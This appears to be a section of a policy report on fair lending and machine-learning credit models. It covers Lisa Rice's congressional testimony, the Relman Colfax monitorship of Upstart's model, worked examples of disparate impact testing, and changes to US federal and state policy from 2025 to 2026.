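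The lenders bear the cost of the 30 loans that fail. Sharing it makes sense because they all gain from the data, whereas a lender that ran the experiment alone would pay for information its competitors might also use. At the same hearing, Kareem Saleh of FairPlay AI suggested that lenders receive some form of credit support for taking on such borrowers, which could move part of the loss elsewhere. Rice agreed and mentioned a Canadian programme that subsidises insurance for people whom ordinary insurers decline, which she said had also produced better data. However the loss is shared, the 30 borrowers would still have defaults on their records unless the lending scheme kept them off.

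### Upstart and education data

Upstart is the best-documented test of alternative data in Rice's hearings, and it used a kind of data she had not asked for. The company supplies banks and credit unions with a machine-learning model for consumer loans, which were typically $10,000 to $12,000 at the time. Besides credit records, the model uses employment history and education, including where a person studied.

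Upstart's chief executive, Dave Girouard, told the task force in May 2021 that the company's model approved 32 per cent more borrowers than a traditional one, at interest rates almost 3.5 percentage points lower, according to the House Financial Services Committee's hearing record. For Black borrowers, he put the gains over the previous three years at 34 per cent more approvals and rates 4 percentage points lower.

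The "traditional model" used for comparison in such figures was hypothetical and did not use machine learning, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago's *Recent Fair Lending Developments* (2019), which described an earlier set of Upstart's results. The figures therefore combine the effects of new data and a new method, so they can't support Girouard's statement that education data "without question" improves access to credit for Black Americans.

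They also show little narrowing of the racial gap. Suppose the traditional model approved 300 of every 1,000 applicants overall and 200 of every 1,000 Black applicants. Increases of 32 per cent overall and 34 per cent for Black applicants would raise those numbers to 396 and 268. Many more Black applicants would get loans, but the gap would grow from 100 to 128 per thousand.

Representative Ayanna Pressley, a Democrat, told the hearing that Upstart had charged graduates of historically Black colleges more than otherwise identical customers. Her claim came from *Educational Redlining* (2020), a report by the Student Borrower Protection Center, a campaign group. The group compared quotes for borrowers who differed only in where they studied, and found that a graduate of Howard University would pay about $3,500 more over five years than one from New York University. Girouard replied that the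 group's conclusions were inaccurate and that his models, though not perfect, "certainly are not discriminatory".

In December 2020 Upstart agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights law organisation, to let the law firm Relman Colfax test its model. Stephen Hayes, who led the firm's work, told the hearing he had not yet reached a view.

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) explains that Upstart had already switched from grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores to grouping them by graduates' average income. Upstart also adjusted the incomes for what it called minority-serving institutions, so that a college whose graduates earned 10 per cent more than the average for such institutions would count as 10 per cent above average overall. It applied this adjustment only where at least 80 per cent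 of students belonged to the same racial group. The federal definitions are different, so some colleges that the government counts as minority-serving would probably not have received it.

Rice did not address any of this in her written statement or her spoken answers that day. When Alma Adams, a graduate of a historically Black university, raised the lending charge and then asked about diversity in technology, Rice talked about recruitment. Her closest example was an Amazon hiring system that marked down graduates of women's colleges. In 2024 she listed education level among the factors that had raised serious concerns in insurance scoring. She also cited the monitor's first report on Upstart in a footnote about testing models, but did not judge the company. Her support for alternative data thus rests on rent and cash flow, which record how a person handles money, unlike a college's average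 graduate income, which describes other people.

#### What the monitor found

The monitor found no evidence that any single variable in the model was a close proxy for race, meaning one that predicted repayment only or mainly because it was correlated with race. It could not rule out that the model was combining several harmless-looking variables into such a proxy. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2021) announced that the first tests of pricing had found no significant disparities. They did find some differences in interest rates for Black, Hispanic and female applicants, but these fell below the monitor's threshold for concern.

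The monitor, Relman Colfax, divided the approval rate for Black applicants by the rate for white applicants and treated any ratio under 0.90 as a gap large enough to investigate. The ratio was below 0.90 in early 2021 and again a year later, according to its *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022). Relman Colfax stressed that this did not prove a violation, because it had not adjusted for creditworthiness and often saw such gaps in other lenders' models. Upstart called the gap an industry-wide problem caused by "decades of racial inequities", according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*.

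None of this settles Pressley's charge. The monitor took no position on the campaign group's study, used a different method and tested the model after Upstart had changed how it treated colleges. The results are reassuring only about the later model's prices.

#### The dispute over a fairer model

The monitor then looked for a version of the model with a smaller approval gap and found one that it thought would probably have worked. Upstart updated its model before the monitor finished the analysis, so the monitor asked it to apply the same method to future versions. Upstart accepted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations but refused this one, because the two sides disagreed about how much accuracy a lender should have to give up.

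Suppose the current model scores 80 on some measure of accuracy, but its true score could plausibly be anywhere from 79 to 81. A fairer model scores 79.5. The monitor would accept the fairer model because its score falls within that range. Upstart instead compared the two models directly, and would reject the fairer one if the half-point drop was statistically reliable.

Upstart reasonably argued that two models tested on the same loans tend to do well or badly together, so one can measure the difference between them more precisely than the performance of either. But a real difference can still be too small to matter. The monitor found that a fairer model was essentially indistinguishable from the existing one at predicting default. Any accuracy lost was apparently in predicting early repayment, which costs investors interest. Upstart replied that it depends on outside lenders and investors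 who are very sensitive to both kinds of accuracy.

At the 2021 hearing, Republican Trey Hollingsworth had argued that Upstart's interests aligned with fairness because the company makes money by finding creditworthy people whom others miss. That is true as long as the more accurate model is also the fairer one. In this case, the fairer model was slightly less accurate, and Upstart chose the more accurate one.

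Upstart proposed a separate programme of lower rates for disadvantaged applicants, which the other parties declined to endorse. It also said it had developed a better way to search for fairer models, but Relman Colfax, the monitor, did not check this claim before its work ended in March 2024. Relman Colfax conceded that a court might agree with Upstart about the accuracy standard, but warned that lenders who insist on equal accuracy would rarely if ever adopt a fairer model, and that their testing could become "window-dressing".

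## Testing lending models for discrimination, and the dispute over disparate impact

Upstart's monitor looked for a fairer model because the company had agreed to outside testing. Rice wants every lender to routinely run such a search. Her case for requiring it depends on disparate impact, since a lender whose model ignores race can usually satisfy the ban on disparate treatment without comparing it with another model.

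### Review from data selection to monitoring

In her written statement to the House Financial Services Committee in May 2021, Rice said that lenders should look for bias when they select data, when they develop and deploy a model, and for as long as they use it. A test of the finished model comes too late to catch some important choices. Nicholas Schmidt, the founder of the fairness-software company SolasAI, gave the Senate Banking Committee an example in January 2024. A developer has to decide whether a borrower counts as delinquent after 60 days without paying or after 90. Someone with an unsteady income may miss two payments and then catch up. The 60-day limit counts more of these people as delinquent, and the model learns to rate similar applicants as riskier.

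In 2022, NFHA published an auditing method called Purpose, Process and Monitoring. Auditors first ask whether the problem needs an algorithm. They then examine the data, how the developers built the model and the harm it could do. Monitoring continues after launch because, as Rice told the senators, a model that works on its first day may not work on its 200th. For example, a lender might train a model mostly on homeowners and then start advertising to renters. Vanessa Perry said these models change so often that it is hard to know which version to examine.

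Rice also wants lenders to use data on race and other protected traits in their tests. A lender can't compare approval rates by race without knowing, or guessing, the race of its applicants. She would keep this information out of individual lending decisions. Mortgage lenders already have to ask applicants about race, but federal rules generally stop other lenders from asking.

Regulators have used estimates in place of the missing data on race. The CFPB guessed the race of car-loan borrowers from their surnames and postcodes. Pat Toomey, the senior Republican on the Senate Banking Committee, mocked the results in December 2022. He said the same method gave an 89 per cent chance that Sherrod Brown, the committee's white chairman, was Black, and a 64 per cent chance that Tim Scott, a Black senator, was white. The method is meant for averages over thousands of borrowers, so two senators are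 an unfair test. Still, Toomey's example is a good argument for letting lenders collect the real data, as Rice wants.

### Comparing two models

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a loan. The lender's current model, A, approves 600 from the first group and 420 from the second. Its developers then build model B, which approves 590 and 490. The lender loses $5,000 on each default and earns $500 on each repaid loan.

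| | Model A | Model B | Model B with more defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, first group | 600 | 590 | 590 |
| Approved, second group | 420 | 490 | 490 |
| Ratio of approval rates | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Expected defaults | 51 | 51 | 60 |
| Expected losses | $255,000 | $255,000 | $300,000 |
| Expected profit after losses | $229,500 | $259,500 | $210,000 |

Model A's unequal approval rates satisfy the first step of a disparate impact claim. A passes the second step because it predicts repayment, which is a legitimate interest, but fails the third because model B serves that interest just as well with a smaller disparity. The lender should therefore switch to B, which is also more profitable. The lender can then keep B, despite the remaining gap, unless someone finds a better alternative.

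The last column is a harder case because if B leads to 60 defaults, it costs the lender $19,500 in profit, or about 8 per cent. The lender and a rejected applicant would disagree about whether B still serves the lender's interest well enough, and neither statute specifies how much profit a lender must give up. Upstart and its monitor disagreed over the same question, but about accuracy instead of profit.

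The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) seems to want a stricter standard than the third step. Its *Request for Information on AI Risks and Modernization in Financial Services* (2026), a 14 August letter to Representative Maxine Waters, says the chosen model should be the "least discriminatory alternative" that meets its design objective. Schmidt told the senators that developers can build a machine-learning model in a practically infinite number of ways by changing the variables, the algorithm or its settings. This makes it easier to find a fairer model, but it also means that no lender could prove it had found the fairest one. A duty to search reasonably would be easier to enforce.

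There is some evidence that alternatives like B exist in practice. Kareem Saleh of FairPlay AI told the House Financial Services Committee in 2021 that fairness tools had in many cases raised approvals for protected groups by 10 to 30 per cent without adding risk. Rice told senators in 2024 that research by NFHA and FairPlay could increase "fairness and access" by about 13 per cent, though she did not explain what that figure measured. These estimates are not neutral, since Saleh and Schmidt both sell tools for this work and NFHA develops its own. The fairer version that Upstart's monitor found is better evidence, because the monitor had no such software to sell.

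### Why lenders avoid the search

Saleh said most lenders use a crude method to search for fairer models. They remove credit scores, run the model again and compare the results for each group. The new model is almost always fairer but less profitable, and regulators have not said what trade-off they would accept.

Lenders also fear that searching for a fairer model could create evidence against them. If a lender finds one but keeps its current model, a rejected applicant's lawyer can use the lender's files to show that it knew about the fairer option. According to Saleh, most lenders therefore write a justification for the model they already have instead of searching. He wanted regulators to explain how to weigh profit against fairness, and to ease the fear of liability for lenders that search thoroughly.

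NFHA has been less willing to support protection from liability. When Waters asked in 2026 whether the law should include safe harbours, which shield companies that meet set conditions, NFHA replied that there was "no basis for immunizing" outside suppliers of AI from fair lending law. That is understandable, since a lender could run a token search just to gain immunity. But it leaves Saleh's problem unresolved, and a narrower rule could protect the search itself while leaving the lender liable if it kept the worse model.

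### What Rice asked of regulators and Congress

Rice asked regulators to train their staff in fair lending, test models thoroughly and treat discrimination as part of every discussion of AI risk. She complained in 2021 that when the federal financial regulators asked the public about AI, they put fair lending last in their questions, apart from subjects such as explainability. At the same hearing, Stephen Hayes wanted regulators to publish their methods for testing models.

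Rice asked Congress that year to encourage federal agencies, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to release more records of individual mortgages, so that outsiders could study bias. She also wanted it to ask the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to review how regulators enforce fair lending law, especially where lenders use AI. She said the last such review dated from 1996.

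By January 2024 Rice wanted more, and the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2024) announced that she would call for a comprehensive law on responsible AI. She told the Senate Banking Committee that companies should audit models before and after release. Her written statement says NFHA also advocates a right to an explanation of automated decisions, and works on deciding when a human process should replace an automated one. On home valuation, for example, Rice said that trained human appraisers were still needed and that automated valuations were only 15 per cent accurate in some communities, though she did not explain how accuracy was measured.

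In 2021, Rice held up the European Union's draft AI law as a model. It classed credit scoring as high-risk. Providers would have to check their data for bias, ensure human oversight, certify the system before release and monitor it afterwards. They could also process data on protected traits to detect bias. Rice acknowledged criticism that the draft relied too much on companies assessing themselves and gave individuals no right to sue.

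The EU adopted the law in 2024 and kept credit scoring on the high-risk list. The duties for high-risk systems were to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027.

### Lawmakers on cost, bias and existing law

Waters, who chaired the House committee in 2021, asked Rice whether federal agencies were doing enough about biased models. Rice said they lacked the staff and resources, and had failed for decades to detect the bias in credit scoring and automated underwriting. Waters told the witnesses to "bring that information to us" as well as taking their complaints to the agencies, so that Congress could legislate. In July 2026, with her party in the minority, Waters issued a list of questions, which NFHA answered in a letter that August.

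Two Republicans at the 2021 hearing, Anthony Gonzalez and Van Taylor, raised concerns about regulation. Gonzalez warned that too much of it could discourage lenders from using AI, and Taylor argued that new rules would raise the cost of lending and therefore interest rates. Girouard conceded that regulation could raise Upstart's costs, but said it could also provide clarity and help the technology spread.

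Gonzalez then asked whether the CFPB could handle 100 companies like Upstart, which had spent years working out its tests with the bureau. Girouard said it could not, and that the industry needed legislation or a rule to standardise testing. His reasons were commercial, but his position was close to Rice's. A common standard would help small banks, which can't negotiate their own tests with a regulator.

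Barry Loudermilk argued that lenders need some bias, because the purpose of underwriting is to favour people who will repay. Girouard preferred to call that accuracy and said bias was always wrong, though they meant much the same thing. Loudermilk wanted a model that considered only facts relevant to repayment and ignored race and sex, but model A could meet that standard and still approve 70 fewer people from the second group than an equally good alternative. Girouard said a separate system should also monitor the model for bias.

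In January 2024, the Republican Mike Rounds asked Schmidt whether companies had to obey the fair lending laws whatever technology they used, and Schmidt agreed that they did. When Cynthia Lummis asked what approach Congress should take, Schmidt said existing regulation covered 90 per cent of the problem. Rice also began with existing law and offered to help senators list the gaps. Perry wanted new federal laws, partly because differing state rules would be hard on small businesses.

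Schmidt also addressed Lummis's worry about rules that cover spreadsheets. He would match the level of oversight to the stakes, so that a spreadsheet would not be regulated like a model that scores millions of people. NFHA could then keep its broad definition of AI without requiring the same audit for everything the definition covers.

The hearing also covered insurance. NAMIC, a trade group for insurance companies, reported in *Senate Banking Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI* that Rice referred to insurance at least 20 times.

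### The case against disparate impact

At the December 2022 hearing, Toomey attacked Rice's legal theory, disparate impact, as "a gift from liberal Democrats to trial lawyers". He accepted that a company could defend itself by proving a business justification, but said the expense and bad publicity could force innocent companies to settle. According to internal CFPB documents he quoted, car lenders had a "powerful incentive to settle", even in cases the bureau might lose. Congress had overturned the bureau's guidance on car lending in 2018.

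Devon Westhill, president of the Center for Equal Opportunity, which campaigns for colour-blind policies, also argued that disparity is not discrimination, because groups differ in many ways that affect lending. He said that lenders who fear lawsuits will watch their racial totals and start making decisions by race. He added that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) does not contain the language about effects that the Supreme Court has relied on to find disparate impact in other laws, including the Fair Housing Act.

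The first argument is true but does not defeat the legal test, which allows a disparity that the lender can justify. The second is stronger because, although Model B may never take an applicant's race as an input, the lender chose it partly for its racial results, and ten fewer people from the first group got loans. Whether that counts as deciding by race depends on whether one looks at the choice of model or the treatment of each applicant. B applies the same rule to everyone, whereas a lender that kept A and lowered the pass mark for the second group would be treating people differently because of race, which is the outcome Westhill feared.

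Toomey did not question Rice, so she never answered him directly. Brown asked her about a CFPB policy that treated discrimination as an "unfair" practice under a separate consumer protection law, and she said the policy clarified an old approach. She cited a 2015 case that the bureau brought with the Navajo Nation over costly loans against tax refunds. She thus answered the charge that the bureau had invented a new power, but not the objections to disparate impact itself.

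Her reply to a later question from Tina Smith was more relevant. Rice paraphrased Alan Greenspan, the former Federal Reserve chairman, as saying that even unintentional discrimination keeps money from its most profitable use. That argument fits the second column of the table, where the fairer model makes more money, but it doesn't help with the third.

Westhill's reading of ECOA was already a serious threat to Rice's position. Even Schmidt, who supports testing for disparate impact, told senators in 2024 that the doctrine applied under the Fair Housing Act and "potentially" under ECOA, depending on the courts.

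### Federal policy since 2025

Regulators had met some of Rice's requests by then. In 2022 the CFPB issued guidance on how lenders using complex algorithms must explain refusals, and in 2023 it joined three other agencies in a statement on enforcing the law against biased automated systems. Schmidt told the senators that the bureau and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, were doing excellent work.

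The Trump administration reversed course. An executive order of April 2025 told agencies to stop using disparate impact as far as the law allows. Its reasoning was close to Westhill's: the threat of liability pushes businesses to consider race and balance their numbers. The Comptroller's office stopped examining banks for disparate impact that July. The main changes to lending policy followed agency by agency:

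- **CFPB:** It withdrew the 2022 guidance on explanations in May 2025. In April 2026 it issued the rule that took disparate impact out of its ECOA regulation, on the ground that the Act's text does not provide for it.
- **Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD):** It proposed in January 2026 to remove disparate impact from its Fair Housing Act regulations and leave the question to the courts.
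- **Federal Housing Finance Agency:** It rescinded fair lending orders and guidance for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and repealed its fair lending regulation in February 2026.
- **Federal Trade Commission (FTC):** It announced in August 2026 that it would no longer pursue disparate impact under ECOA.

The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, so HUD can drop its regulations but can't remove the liability. The Court has never decided whether ECOA does too. A mortgage lender that keeps model A therefore still runs a legal risk, while a car lender has much less reason to look for model B. However, the CFPB's rule does not bind the courts, which since 2024 have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

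NFHA sued the CFPB over the rule in May 2026, and the case was still open in August. In its letter to Waters, NFHA argues that without pressure from regulators, lenders will stop testing and leave discrimination in their models. It cites *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), a study by Emily Black and colleagues, as evidence that federal supervision supported much of the effective compliance work at financial firms. NFHA's argument is plausible given Saleh's account that lenders were reluctant to search even when regulators expected it.

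A September 2025 GAO report on technology for homebuyers partly answered Rice's request for a GAO review. It recommended that the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) tell Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in writing how to comply with fair lending law. The FHFA neither agreed nor disagreed, and had not acted on the recommendation by mid-August 2026. Instead of renewing Rice's request for more mortgage data, NFHA's letter suggests that companies publish a list of the variables their models consider, or at least keep one for regulators to inspect. Such a list would cost little to produce, but it would not show how a model combines the variables.

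Senator Edward Markey introduced the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act in 2024 and again in 2025. This comprehensive bill would require independent audits much like those Rice wants, but Congress has not passed it. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) now also wants Congress to protect private enforcement. It says individuals can sue under both statutes but will struggle to detect discrimination by a model on their own, and that the administration keeps trying to cut off federal money for the local groups that could help them. Those groups are NFHA's members, so it has a financial interest in the request, though its argument is reasonable.

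States can still act. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest, after alleging that the company had failed to test its models for disparate impact and had used data about applicants' colleges that disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. But a presidential order of December 2025 sought to limit state AI laws, and in July 2026 the FTC said in a proposed policy statement that federal law overrides some state rules against biased AI. The FTC's theory is that a company deceives its customers if it alters accurate results to satisfy such a rule.

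NFHA replied that the FTC had shown no deception, and that state fair lending laws had coexisted with the federal ban on deceptive practices for decades. It also pointed to the years before the 2008 crash, when federal bank regulators blocked states from policing lenders. The FTC's theory could apply only where the fairer model predicts less well, because switching to an equally accurate model does not make a lender's results less accurate.
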